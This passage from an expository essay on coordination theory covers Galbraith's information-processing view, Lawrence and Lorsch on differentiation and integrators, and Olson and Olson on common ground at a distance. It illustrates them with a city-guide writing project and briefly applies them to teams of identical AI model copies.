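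So a project can do without a manager for one kind of dependency and rely heavily on a manager for another. *Coordination of Free/Libre Open Source Software development* found a similar split in three successful open-source projects, which managed dependencies between tasks much as a proprietary project did but clearly differed from it in how they matched tasks with people. Anyone who cites Linux as proof that large projects can run without managers therefore has to specify which part of the work they mean.

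### Ninety-six pages and five ways to share them

Crowston asks whether several tasks can use a resource at once and whether another task can use it later. Information can be both shared and reused. A meeting room can't be shared by several tasks at once, but people can take turns using it. A printed page in the city guide can be neither shared nor reused, because once the museum chapter fills it, no other chapter can. The options for the guide's page budget are then to divide the pages among the chapters, get more pages, or drop a chapter.

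Getting more pages may be the simplest remedy. If the printer works in sections of 16 pages, the next size up is 112, which would use more paper but may end the dispute. If the budget is fixed, the table lists five ways to divide the pages. First come first served requires a running count that everyone can see, and it encourages writers to submit hasty drafts. An equal budget requires someone to set and check it. A priority order requires agreement on which chapters matter most, and a managerial decision requires a manager who has read them. Bidding requires something to bid with, or every writer will ask for every page.

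Pages allotted to one writer can still be reassigned until the guide goes to press. When the museum closes, its writer could offer the six spare pages on a list that all twelve writers can see. That takes up to 23 messages: the offer reaches eleven people, as many as eleven reply, and one is told the pages are theirs. An editor who already knows the state of every chapter needs only two messages, one from the museum writer and one to the writer of the markets chapter. But the writers have to keep the editor informed. Two weekly reports from each of the twelve come to 24 messages, more than the 21 saved by a single reassignment, so on this rough count the editor is worth having only if pages change hands often.

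The list would therefore let the writers find out where the spare pages could go, which had seemed to require a manager. It wouldn't settle who gets them if the writers of the markets and nightlife chapters both wanted all six. The writers could agree to favor the first reply, or they could spend points from a fixed allowance, which somebody would have to issue and keep track of. Neither method is likely to measure which chapter would serve readers better. An editor would at least try to judge that, whether well or badly.

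### Patterns without predictions

The method produced five ways to share the pages but did not rank them. The message count was a separate calculation, and a different assumption about how often chapters change would have reversed its result. This lack of ranking is the main objection to coordination theory, and Crowston and colleagues concede most of it in their review of the theory's first ten years. Critics had said that it was not a theory. They call it a "pattern model", which explains a case by showing that it fits a known pattern, and agree that it is hard to test in its current form. Most researchers who used the typology had assumed, without checking, that mechanisms carry over from one setting to another, and few had said what makes one mechanism better than another.

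They reply that a theory consists of concepts as well as laws, and that researchers need the concepts first to know what data to collect. Crowston adds that the theory makes no strong predictions about any one organization but does suggest some trends across many, such as more use of markets as communication gets cheaper. In Crowston's view, the proper test of the theory is whether people who design or redesign a process find it useful.

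That standard is reasonable for a design aid but lenient for a theory, and even so the record is modest. Of 232 citing works that Crowston and colleagues could read, about half only mentioned the theory, and 46 made some use of its typology, including 11 by Malone and his associates. The typology is more useful for refuting claims that a manager is needed than for establishing them. A single working alternative shows that a dependency doesn't always require a manager, but not that the alternative would work as well elsewhere.

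Malone and colleagues field-tested their electronic handbook of business processes with a team of about eight people, who used it to rethink hiring at a company whose divisions were bidding against each other for the same candidates. The handbook classified hiring as a kind of buying, which led the team to Motorola's system for rating its suppliers and then to the idea of rating recruiters. The idea was new to the team, but the team could not learn from the handbook whether rating recruiters would stop the divisions from outbidding each other. Malone and colleagues describe such field studies as illustrations, not controlled experiments.

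## Galbraith on uncertainty and exceptions

Malone and Crowston listed several remedies for each dependency but gave no way to rank them. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith had already proposed a measure for comparing them, the amount of information people have to process during the work. In a 1973 book and the 1974 article *Organization Design*, he used this measure to explain why organizations with uncertain tasks take different forms from those with predictable ones. He started from Herbert Simon's theory of cognitive limits, which implies that one person can take in and decide only so much in a day.

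Daft and Lengel quote Galbraith's definition of uncertainty, which is the information a task requires minus the information the organization already has. By this definition, the city guide is a more uncertain task for twelve newcomers than for twelve people who grew up in the city, even if both groups pass work among their members in the same way.

Galbraith's (1968) case study of Boeing in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* shows most clearly how he differs from Thompson. Boeing's airliners all went through design, materials, fabrication, assembly and testing in that order, so Thompson's typology would recommend a plan for each of them. But the 747 was a more uncertain task than the 707. Absences, machine breakdowns and rejected parts make any schedule less accurate from the day it is made, and Galbraith argued that a schedule loses accuracy faster when the task is more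 uncertain.

### From rules to an overloaded editor

In Galbraith's account, rules and plans cover the situations someone foresaw, and workers refer anything else to a manager who has a view of everyone affected. This works well as long as exceptions are rare.

The editor's daily load is the number of writers, times the exceptions each raises per day, times the minutes each exception takes. If the twelve writers each raise two a day and each exception takes fifteen minutes, the editor spends six hours a day on exceptions. If each writer raised only one a week, the load would average 36 minutes a day over a five-day week, which hardly justifies a full-time editor.

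Suppose the city starts rebuilding its tram lines and the uncertainty doubles. The writers now raise 48 exceptions a day, which take twelve hours to settle. An editor who works eight hours a day falls behind by 16 exceptions daily. After five days, 80 are waiting, and a writer with a new question waits two and a half working days for an answer.

Delays set in well before that point. If questions arrive at random and each takes *s* minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as

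wait = *s* × *ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *ρ* is the share of the editor's day that the questions fill. At six hours out of eight, *ρ* is 0.75 and the average wait is 22.5 minutes. At 90% of the day, it is 67.5 minutes. So more uncertainty creates more need for coordination, but one central coordinator can supply only a limited amount of it. A lone editor is most useful when exceptions are common enough to need one and rare enough for one person to handle.

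### Four ways to relieve the editor

Galbraith described four responses to overload. Slack resources and self-contained tasks reduce the need to process information, while vertical information systems and lateral relations raise the capacity to process it. The table applies each response to the twelve-hour day. Its assumptions are invented, so it shows how each response changes the sum but not which is best.

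| Response | Effect | Assumption | Editor's load | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack resources | Less need | The schedule is 50% longer, so 32 exceptions arise a day | 8 hours | A later guide |
| Self-contained tasks | Less need | Teams stop sharing a photographer and a mapmaker, which removes half the exceptions | 6 hours | Duplicate staff, less specialization |
| Vertical information systems | More capacity | A live record of pages and deadlines cuts each decision to 7 minutes | 5 hours 36 minutes | Building the record and keeping it current |
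| Lateral relations | More capacity | Writers settle two of every three exceptions in pairs | 4 hours | 80 minutes of each writer's day |

Slack means spare time, money, stock or staff. Galbraith's example comes from John Rockart's research on medical clinics where patients see several specialists. Nobody knows in advance which doctors a new patient will need or for how long. A rural clinic dealt with this by letting patients wait in line, which kept its doctors busy without scheduling. The patients accepted the wait because they treated the trip almost as a vacation and hotels were cheap.

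Patients at a clinic in a large city would not wait like that, so a central staff of twenty scheduled their appointments. But patients missed appointments and doctors were called away, so doctors still averaged fifteen idle minutes a day and patients waited half an hour per appointment. The clinic switched to a system that updated the schedule continuously, which cost about $75,000 more a year in 1960s money. Another clinic tried to reduce the uncertainty by sending new patients a long questionnaire, so that it could make a diagnosis and book the right doctors before the patients arrived. Galbraith concluded that clinics doing the same kind of work can use different systems and all be effective, as long as the parts of each system fit together.

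Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of the four responses gets slack anyway, because its performance drops. If nobody relieves the editor, for example, the guide comes out late or with mistakes.

With self-contained tasks, each group has what it needs to produce its own part. Boeing considered this after 1964, when demand for jets rose and every delay began to lose it sales. It had relied on slack in the schedules of the 707 and 727 but could no longer allow as much. Separate units for the tail, wing and body would have split one large scheduling problem into several smaller ones. Boeing instead kept its specialized departments and paid for a far more detailed central scheduling system for the 747. Management judged that the gains from specialization outweighed the expense.

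A vertical information system gives the person who decides a wider or more current view. Galbraith illustrates the problem with a narrow view using a machine-shop dispatcher who picks the next job whenever a machine becomes free. The dispatcher knows the local queue but not that an urgent order in another department will need the machine in an hour. If the dispatcher starts a long job, the shop has to interrupt it and set up the machine twice. Someone who could see both departments would run a 45-minute job first. A central schedule drawn up every two weeks would cover both departments but would soon be out of date. Airline reservation systems such as American Airlines' SABRE avoided both problems because they covered every flight and recorded each booking as it happened, but they were very expensive.

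Lateral relations let the people affected settle an exception without sending it up the hierarchy. They range from a phone call between two writers to task forces and full-time integrators who reconcile specialized groups. In the table, 32 fifteen-minute conversations a day, each between two writers, take 16 hours of the writers' time. Lateral relations work only if the writers know whom to call, and the museum writer did not.

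### Microtasks have no channel for exceptions

Galbraith's self-contained groups have the resources and authority to handle their own surprises. A Boeing wing unit, for example, could have rearranged its own schedule. A microtask isn't self-contained in this sense, even though a stranger can do it without consulting anybody, because a worker paid a few cents to list the prices at a noodle bar can't rearrange any of the work.

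Suppose the bar has closed. If the requester hasn't provided a way to report this, the worker can leave the form blank, copy last year's prices from a website or describe the bar next door, and the requester may never learn of the closure. An editor's log would contain no exceptions, but that wouldn't show that the work needs no manager.

Taking the majority answer of three workers corrects for one careless worker, but not for three who all find the bar closed and copy the old prices. The requester could add a box marked "permanently closed", so that a rule covers that exception. A box for anything else unexpected would cover more, but somebody would have to read what workers wrote in it. If 2% of a thousand microtasks produced an exception, and each exception took fifteen minutes to settle, settling them all would take five hours.

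### Matching capacity to need

Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, generalized Galbraith's reasoning to argue that an organization should perform best when its capacity to process information fits the need its uncertainty creates. Too little capacity leaves questions unanswered, and too much wastes time on meetings and reports. They expected each task to have a set of feasible structures to choose from rather than a single best one.

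Galbraith's own early data gave this kind of claim weak support. He analyzed 32 research and development projects for NASA and the US Department of Defense to find what predicted cost and schedule overruns. The projects most likely to overrun had heavy subcontracting, specialized departments, and no PERT, a scheduling method that charts which tasks must finish before others can start. This fits the theory, since specialization without a wide view should cause trouble. But the strongest effect, which he hadn't predicted, was that projects with heavy subcontracting and no PERT did best of all if their staff worked in project teams. He could offer "no obvious explanation" for this. The analysis had eight explanatory terms for 32 projects, so neither result is reliable.

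Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance, and Task Characteristics*, had much better data. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the 350 engineers and scientists of a corporate laboratory recorded whom they had talked to about work. Managers rated the technical performance of the laboratory's 61 projects. Projects with more total communication did not perform better. But among research projects, the most complex kind in the laboratory, those whose members communicated more with each other did perform better. Technical service projects, which improved existing products and processes, showed no such relationship, and those whose members talked more about administration performed worse.

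Performance also depended on who did the communicating. Technical service projects did better when a few people handled most of the contact with outside professionals, while research projects did better when everyone took part. Katz and Tushman concluded that complex tasks need widespread direct contact and that routine ones can rely more on the hierarchy. This fits Galbraith's argument that a hierarchy becomes overloaded, and is evidence against simply adding a manager whenever work becomes uncertain. However, the results are correlations, and a project that is going well may give people more to talk about.

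Keller (1994), in *Technology Information-Processing Fit and the Performance of R-and-D Project Groups*, tested the matching claim more directly in 98 project groups. Keller measured fit as the absolute difference between a group's need to process information and how much it processed, so too much processing counted against a group as much as too little. When need was measured by how nonroutine the technology was, fit predicted managers' ratings of project quality, both at the time and a year later. When need was measured by how hard the technology was to analyze, fit did not predict performance. Support for the matching claim therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty is measured.

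Galbraith treated rules as a substitute for communication, because a situation that a rule covers never reaches the manager. Gittell's *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* (2002), a study of patient care, challenges this part of the model. In that study, routines improved performance by strengthening interaction among staff, not by replacing it. If that holds more widely, a good rule may save the editor time but leave the writers with as much to discuss as before.

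### Measuring uncertainty without measuring the structure

The most serious objection to the matching claim is that it may be circular. Uncertainty depends on what the organization already knows and what each task requires, and both depend partly on how it has divided the work. Moving a starting point is an ordinary edit if one person writes both walking routes, but an exception if two people write them. A researcher who measured uncertainty by counting exceptions would partly be measuring the structure, and would rate a microtask project as perfectly certain.

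Researchers have tried to avoid this by using outside indicators, such as the number of new products or how fast a market changes. These don't depend directly on who reports to whom, but they are crude, and a firm may launch more products because its structure is flexible. Katz and Tushman had people classify their project's task and, separately, record their conversations. This is better, though the same people supplied both sets of data. Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings (2013), in *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs*, defend the idea of fit but urge more caution with methods that reduce organizations to separate variables. A stronger test would give differently organized groups the same task with the same surprises.

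Galbraith's definition also assumes that people know what they need to find out. Daft and Lengel compare this to the game of twenty questions, in which every answer narrows the possibilities. But managers often face what Daft and Lengel call equivocality, where a situation has several conflicting interpretations and nobody is sure what to ask. In their example, managers deciding whether to acquire another company can't settle the question with data, so they have to talk until they agree on what the problem is.

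For this reason, Daft and Lengel doubt that one response to overload can easily replace another. Databases and reports work well for answering many clear questions, while meetings are better for unclear ones. If the writers disagree about whether the guide is for families or for students, a live record of everyone's pages won't help them. A meeting on the first morning might take all twelve writers three hours, but it could spare the editor weeks of separate questions about how many nightclubs to include.

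## Lawrence and Lorsch on specialists and integrators

The calculation of the editor's load allowed fifteen minutes for every exception, whoever raised it. But two writers who think alike might settle a question in five minutes, while a historian and a restaurant critic might need more than an hour. In *Organization and environment* (1967), Lawrence and Lorsch explain that specialists come to think differently because their jobs require it. When they also depend on each other, the firm may need an integrator, someone whose job is to reconcile their work.

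### Why good specialists are hard to combine

Lawrence and Lorsch studied how specialized groups differ in goals, time horizon, working style and formality, and called these differences differentiation. Working style means how far people put the task before their relations with colleagues, or the reverse. A production manager watches costs, learns within hours if a machine is badly set, and works under detailed rules. A research chemist may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good, and a weekly inspection would only get in the way.

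Integration is the quality of collaboration between groups that have to work together. A firm with many committees can still have poor integration if its departments don't cooperate.

The two conflict because each department's outlook suits the part of the world it deals with. If the chemists adopted the production manager's habits, the two departments would get on better, but the chemistry would suffer. Krings-Klebe and Schreiner, in *The Pendulum Stops Here*, add that a team of five or ten people quickly develops shared habits that make coordination feel effortless. A second team develops different habits, and each team then finds the other hard to understand. Companies can also bring in such differences when they buy other businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrating the Enterprise* gives the example of OgilvyOne, which kept buying internet marketing companies unlike its traditional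 direct-marketing businesses.

The chemist and the production manager may share a bonus for a successful product and still disagree about whether it needs another six months of tests. Their disagreement comes from a difference in outlook, not the conflict of interest that Victor and Blackburn measured, so changing how the firm pays them wouldn't settle it.

### Ten firms in three industries

Lawrence and Lorsch published the research as an article and a book, both in 1967. For the article, they compared six plastics firms, using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, they looked at sales, production and research departments, which had to meet the demands of the market, technical and economic conditions, and science, respectively. The book added two food companies and two container makers, with a stronger and a weaker performer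 in each pair.

To measure differentiation, they compared the departments' answers on each of the four attributes. For time horizon, for example, managers estimated how much of their time went to matters that would affect profits within a month and how much to matters that would take a year or more. To measure integration, managers rated the relations between pairs of departments on a seven-point scale. They measured performance by changes in profits and sales over five years and by the share of sales from new products.

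Within a firm, the departments that differed most from each other tended to collaborate worst, as one would expect if differentiation and integration conflict. Yet the most successful plastics firms kept their departments highly differentiated and still found ways to integrate them well.

The ways they found depended on the industry. Galbraith's 1974 article drew on the same research to compare the successful firms:

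| Industry | Conditions | Beyond rules, plans, hierarchy and direct contact | Integrators as a share of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | Fast-changing science and products | An integrating department, and permanent teams at three levels | 22% |
| Food | Moderate change | Individual integrators and temporary task forces | 17% |
| Containers | Stable products and technology | Nothing further | 0% |

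The container firms are the most informative case for the question about managers, because their departments did depend on each other. Customers wanted cans of consistent quality delivered on time, so sales had to know the production schedule before promising anything. But both departments thought only a few weeks ahead and judged success in much the same way, and the facts they needed changed slowly enough for senior managers to keep up. When sales and production disagreed, a senior manager could understand both sides and decide. In plastics, a senior manager would have had to judge a chemist's opinion about a new polymer, a customer's complaint and the capacity of the plant, all of which might change within a month.

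### What effective integrators were like

Effective integrators had an outlook between those of the groups they linked. In plastics, they cared about both scientific results and next quarter's orders. An integrator who thought like a salesperson was of little use to sales, where people already thought that way, and had trouble getting the chemists to listen.

Integrators' influence came more from their knowledge than from their rank. Strauss's study of purchasing departments (1962–63) describes an example, the purchase engineers whom some departments employed. They reported to purchasing but spent most of their time with the engineers, helping them choose components and write specifications. Because purchase engineers helped early, they could introduce purchasing's point of view before a design was finished and its designers had stopped listening.

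To learn how managers handled disagreements, Lawrence and Lorsch also asked them how well various proverbs described what happened in their firm. People in the successful firms more often confronted a conflict, which meant they discussed the disagreement openly and worked through it until they had an answer that fitted the facts. The alternatives were to smooth it over to preserve good relations or to let the more powerful side force its choice.

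An integrator can't necessarily change who does what, as a manager can. Integrators have some power over decisions that cut across departments, but none over the departments' staff. Galbraith described three degrees of that power, using a budget as his example. An integrator may only approve the budget that the departments have drawn up, may draft it for their approval, or may set it and pay the departments for their work. An integrator who sets the budget can move work around almost as a manager would, while one who only approves it depends mostly on persuasion.

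Integrators can also protect specialization. Galbraith described a data-processing department that organized its staff by project. It delivered on time, but the technical quality was poor and the programmers were unhappy. The department had integrated too tightly around its projects, and its specialists had lost touch with their own fields. It added one integrator for the systems analysts and another for the programmers. The two integrators looked after the specialists' skills and agreed with the project managers on who should work where.

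### A historian, a cartographer and a critic

Suppose three specialists are planning the old-town walk for the city guide and disagree about the route, though each is right by the standards of their own trade. The historian wants the walk to cross a merchants' quarter that the city demolished in the 1890s, where there is now nothing to see. The cartographer objects that the lanes there are too narrow to print legibly. The critic wants the walk to end at a restaurant that opened in the spring and may not last the year.

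A rough score shows how far apart they are. The ratings below are invented, and run from 1 to 5.

| Attribute | Historian | Cartographer | Critic | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (1 = a good evening, 5 = an accurate record) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Time horizon (1 = this month, 5 = decades) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Working style (1 = task first, 5 = people first) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Formality (1 = few rules, 5 = many) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

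The differences add up to a gap of 7 between the historian and the cartographer, 11 between the cartographer and the critic, and 12 between the historian and the critic. The integrator's gap is 4 with the historian, 3 with the cartographer and 8 with the critic. If the historian and the critic talk through the integrator, they face gaps of 4 and 8 instead of one of 12. The cartographer is also in the middle on goals and time, but is too attached to rules to be a good go-between for the critic.

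An integrator might start by noting that the guide will stay in print for three years. The restaurant can go in a box that is easy to replace at the next printing. A paragraph at the nearest corner can describe the lost quarter, so the cartographer doesn't have to draw its lanes. Smoothing over the conflict would more likely produce a walk with a short detour to an empty lot, an illegible label and an incomplete recommendation.

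If three general travel writers replaced the specialists, the same drafts would go back and forth, so Thompson's typology would give both groups the same remedy. Lawrence and Lorsch's account predicts that the specialists are more likely to need an integrator. It also predicts that they need one only if their work is interdependent. If the historian writes an essay for the front of the guide and the critic writes listings for the back, they can disagree without harming the book. The need for an integrator should therefore grow both with how differently people think and with how much they depend on each other.

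Krings-Klebe and Schreiner think a standard interface can do much of this work. Teams keep their own methods but agree on how they specify outputs, make commitments and settle disputes, much as different kinds of computers use a common protocol to exchange data over the internet. They write that with such interfaces, the trade-off that Lawrence and Lorsch identified "can be laid to rest". For the guide, the interface could require every stop on a walk to have map coordinates, forty words of text and the date someone last checked it.

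That would prevent many small disputes, but it wouldn't settle whether the walk should cross the lost quarter. Krings-Klebe and Schreiner's own scheme includes mediation for conflicts that the interface doesn't resolve, and a mediator whom both sides trust is doing much of an integrator's job. Their evidence consists of analogies from engineering and examples such as Amazon Web Services and the Spanish bank BBVA, with no comparison group of similar firms that lacked such interfaces. An interface probably reduces how much integrating someone has to do, and a good one may reduce it a lot.

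### How much ten firms can show

Ten firms are very few for a theory about organizations in general. The food and container industries each provided only one comparison between a stronger and a weaker firm. If the quality of collaboration were unrelated to performance, the stronger firm would still have better collaboration in both industries a quarter of the time.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A firm with rising profits can afford an integrating department, and its managers may rate their colleagues kindly because business is good. Comparisons between departments within a firm are less open to this objection, because high profits can't explain why sales gets on better with production than with research. The findings therefore support the claim that differences in outlook make collaboration harder more strongly than the claim that integrators make firms successful.

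The study also can't show whether complexity or rapid change creates the need for integrators, because plastics firms faced both and container firms faced neither. The two don't always go together. A surgeon's work, for example, is complicated but fairly predictable.

Lawrence and Lorsch measured uncertainty by asking managers how uncertain their surroundings seemed, a method later researchers questioned. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973) found no significant correlation between those scales and objective measures of volatility. Snyder and Glueck (1982) found positive correlations when they used industry analysts' judgments instead. Pennings (1975) looked for links between environment and structure in forty branches of a brokerage and found few, though branches of one firm in one industry may not vary enough to reveal them.

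Brown and Blandin attempted a replication in the United States and Denmark. According to Lammers, they chose electronics firms in both countries to represent an uncertain environment. For the secure environment, they used wood products firms in the United States but process industry companies in Denmark. This makes the countries harder to compare, because a difference between the firms in secure environments could come from the industry instead of the country.

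### When all the workers are alike

Copies of one AI model with the same instructions should have nearly the same goals, time horizon and habits. By Lawrence and Lorsch's reasoning, a team of such copies has little need for an integrator, however often its members pass work back and forth. It may still need a manager for Galbraith's reason, since even identical workers can run into situations the plan didn't cover.

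But a team of copies also loses the benefits of differentiation. Three copies of a generalist may agree on the walk within seconds because none of them has the information that the lanes are too narrow to print. Easy agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), a study of structure and diversity in AI teams, draws on a theory that people from diverse backgrounds can outperform more uniform teams because they bring broader perspectives.

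Developers can try to make the copies differ by assigning them roles. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates the role from the model that fills it. It defines an organization as a set of roles *R*, a function *μ*: *R* → *M* that assigns each role a model from a set *M* of available models, one coordination mechanism, and a list of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. This definition allows *μ* to assign the same model to every role, so the historian, the cartographer and the critic could all be the same model with different instructions.

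The definition allows only one coordination mechanism per organization, but the successful plastics firms used several at once. They had rules and a hierarchy, like the container firms, but these weren't enough, so they added teams and an integrating department. A developer who wants a similar mix would have to extend the definition or split the agents into several organizations.

Giving a model a role may change its outlook or only its vocabulary. If the copy playing the historian does put accuracy above legibility, it will bring the team some of a specialist's value, but also some of the disagreements that an integrator has to resolve. A developer could test whether roles change outlook by asking each copy the kind of questions Lawrence and Lorsch asked managers, about what matters most and how far ahead to look, and measuring how much the answers differ.

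## Olson and Olson on shared understanding at a distance

Lawrence and Lorsch's specialists disagreed because their jobs had given them different outlooks. Even two people who share an outlook can spoil each other's work if neither knows what the other knows. In *Distance Matters*, Olson and Olson (2000) used this problem to explain why teams spread over several sites so often struggle. They drew on more than ten years of field and laboratory studies, many of them their own.

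Olson and Olson argue that remote work has a chance of succeeding when workers share a lot of common ground, their work is loosely coupled, they have a reason to collaborate, and they already have the habits that their technology requires. The lack of either of the last two conditions can be enough to make a project fail. At one consultancy, which paid people for their individual expertise, staff had no incentive to share their best ideas through the program Lotus Notes. But common ground and coupling bear most directly on whether work needs a manager.

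### How people build common ground

Common ground is knowledge that people share and know that they share. Two route writers may both know that a footbridge is closed, but if neither knows that the other knows, each has to plan for the chance that the other will send readers across it.

Some common ground comes from a shared background, and people build the rest as they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding and divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person says something in the presentation phase, and the other gives evidence of having understood it in the acceptance phase. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood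 it.

Evidence of understanding can be a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention. Both people stop looking for it when they believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", so the standard depends on what they are doing. In British calls to directory inquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, whereas people swapping gossip rarely need to be so careful.

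Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep their joint effort low, and that the effort depends on the medium. The table gives part of their comparison.

| Medium | Same surroundings | See each other | Hear each other | Immediate | Can reread | Can revise before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Video call | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
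| Telephone | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Typed chat | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Email | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Email suits information the reader may want to check twice, such as a list of opening hours, but it makes it hard to tell when someone is confused.

People in one room also pick up information that nobody sends on purpose. Olson and Olson watched software teams whose members overheard discussions and joined them. In one design meeting, someone sketched an idea in the air with his hands, and a colleague later referred to it by pointing at the same spot. By contrast, a video conference between London and Chicago started 45 minutes late, and the people in London didn't know why until a participant walked in covered in melting snow. When people have fewer cues, they misunderstand each other more often. If correcting a misunderstanding takes too much effort,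 they leave it uncorrected and carry on.

### Tightly coupled work

Olson and Olson use "coupling" to mean the extent and kind of communication that work requires. Tightly coupled work is nonroutine or even ambiguous, its parts depend heavily on each other, and the people doing it need frequent, complex exchanges with quick replies. Loosely coupled work has fewer dependencies or is more routine. A travel voucher, for example, needs approval before payment, but everyone knows the procedure, so nobody has to discuss it.

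Coupling is therefore a separate distinction from Thompson's patterns. The joint list of bakeries, for example, is reciprocal work but loosely coupled. Coupling also depends partly on who does the work. When their routes cross, two writers who have produced four guides together can settle the matter in one message, while strangers may need an afternoon.

This makes coupling hard to measure, because an observer who finds little conversation between two sites can't tell whether the work requires little or people have given up trying to talk.

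Olson and Olson advised putting ambiguous, tightly coupled work in one place. They recommended that links between sites be straightforward and fairly formal, so that when someone emails a request to several people, it is clear which of them has to act.

### The evidence for keeping such work together

The laboratory evidence came from more than 70 groups of three people who had worked together before. Each group spent an hour and a half designing an automatic post office. Remote groups with a shared text editor and an audio link produced worse designs than groups in one room. Remote groups that also had video produced designs as good as those made face to face, but they spent more effort clarifying what they meant and discussing how to do the work.

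Video helped more when people had less in common. In a 1999 study by Veinott and colleagues, pairs from different countries who spoke English as a second language reconciled two slightly different maps significantly better with video than with sound alone. At least part of the difficulty of working at a distance therefore comes from poor communication, which a better channel can reduce. It is less clear how much video can help. According to *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004), pairs working side by side consistently outperformed pairs using communication tools, but studies that used video to give both partners a view of the work had mixed results.

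In the field, Olson and Olson studied six software teams at one company, each working in a shared room. The teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time as the company average and cut the time to market by two thirds. They had also learned a new development method and had no other projects, so the gains can't all be attributed to the shared room.

In the field studies of remote teams, companies repeatedly tried close collaboration across sites and then reorganized the work to avoid it. One split its software design into modules and gave each module to a single site. Another reconciled its financial figures by region instead of by product line, so that the people involved were in the same place or at least the same time zone. These reorganizations show that the work was hard to do at a distance, but not that the new arrangements gave better results.

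One apparent exception was a telecommunications company where more than a thousand engineers at four main sites maintained millions of lines of code. The structure of the software had hardly changed in a decade, everyone followed the same process, and a newcomer took about two years to learn what the others knew. Olson and Olson conclude that so much shared knowledge had made the work moderately or loosely coupled. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one could say that almost any successful remote team had loosely coupled work or plenty of common ground. Olson and Olson present their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

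### Teams that did better when they depended on each other

Bjørn, Esbensen and colleagues (2014), in *Does distance still matter*, tested the claims against four ethnographic studies of software teams spread across countries. Common ground was still a problem, but the advice about loose coupling did not fit these teams. Bjørn (2016) later wrote in *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research* that collaboration in all four cases worked best where the task tied remote colleagues closely together.

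Bjørn's explanation is about motivation. Working with a remote colleague means booking a room, getting the video link to work and explaining things a colleague at the same site would already know. Developers who can finish a task without that trouble will do so. If neither site can finish alone, the developers have to talk, so they become willing to make the effort.

Jensen's *Persistent Discontinuities in Global Software Development Teams* (2014) describes one of the four cases in detail. GlobalSoft, a Danish company, had up to forty people in Denmark and the Philippines building a system for Danish public authorities. At first the company worked much as *Distance Matters* would recommend. It divided the system into four releases, gave each to one site, and relied on long written specifications and a Danish software architect who was the main link between the offices.

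The first release from the Philippines was well below the expected quality. The Danes had worded the specification carefully, but the Filipino developers said they needed to know more about the Danish institutions that would use the software. Some Danish concepts, such as food and health inspectors, had no counterpart in the Philippines, so the developers could see that they needed an explanation. Pensions and social security numbers caused more trouble because both sides had the words but meant different things by them, and such a misunderstanding could go unnoticed until it was built into the software.

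At first, the Filipino developers sent all their questions to the Danish architect, who had little time left for anything else. The team then chose a Filipino systems analyst to discuss the work with the architect at length and explain it to the other developers. Two Danish architects flew out to present the next release. Late in the project, testers in the two countries met by video every day, without an agenda. People on both sides called the collaboration the best they had experienced.

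The project was nevertheless late and over budget, and the client fined the company. Closer coupling was only one of several changes. GlobalSoft had also stopped paying the Philippine office a fixed price per task, managers had begun to attend daily meetings, and two Danish groups that had barely known of each other's work had moved in together. The daily meetings can't explain why the five people at an evaluation meeting called the collaboration the best to date, because those meetings began about four months after the evaluation. The visits and the analyst's long discussions may explain it.

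Close coupling at a distance also burdened the workers. In another of the four cases, developers in India worked until ten at night to join daily meetings with American clients. The meetings were part of Scrum, a method that organizes software work into short cycles. The developers said they preferred to return to the older method of completing one stage at a time. *Is Scrum fit for global software engineering*, a review of the research, lists 40 challenges in using Scrum across sites. Teams still needed rules even with frequent contact. Esbensen and Bjørn (2014), in *Routine and Standardization in Global Software Development*, describe a team that developed standards and routines to manage its dependencies.

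### How both findings can hold

Olson and Olson mostly compared remote work with work in the same room, whereas Bjørn and colleagues compared more and less closely coupled work among people who were already apart. So tightly coupled work could go best in one room and still go better at a distance than badly divided work.

The time scales also differ. In a ninety-minute laboratory session, people must make the full effort of explaining themselves and have little time to benefit from it. Over a three-year project, they can benefit from the same effort many times, provided that they stay. At GlobalSoft they often didn't. The Danish project leader alone changed three times, and the project lost some common ground with each departure.

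GlobalSoft's releases had also always depended heavily on each other, and the plan had reduced contact between the offices without reducing that dependence. Advice to separate the work helps only if the work can be separated. If it can't, tight coupling can probably build the knowledge that collaboration needs, but only if people have time, a good communication channel and a reason to make the effort. None of the four cases had a comparison group, so it is uncertain how much each of these conditions matters.

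### Two routes that cross

These findings lead to a prediction that the earlier theories don't make. If workers fail because they don't understand each other, a manager who only relays their messages won't help much, and a better way for the workers to talk to each other may make a manager unnecessary.

Suppose the old-town walk and the hill walk in the city guide are meant to cross at "the steps by the church". The church has two flights of steps, and each writer is thinking of a different one. The old-town writer tells the editor about the crossing, the editor passes it on, and the hill writer replies that the steps are fine. Everyone has agreed, but the routes don't meet. Neither the hill writer nor the editor, who has never been there, had any reason to ask which steps were meant.

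In Clark and Brennan's terms, the editor has replaced one contribution with two. The hill writer's evidence of understanding goes to the editor, who can't judge it, instead of to the other writer, who could. A second editor would relieve an overloaded one, as Galbraith's account implies, but wouldn't reveal the second flight of steps. On a video call with a shared map, the hill writer could point to one flight and ask "this one?", and the two writers would clear up the mistake in seconds.

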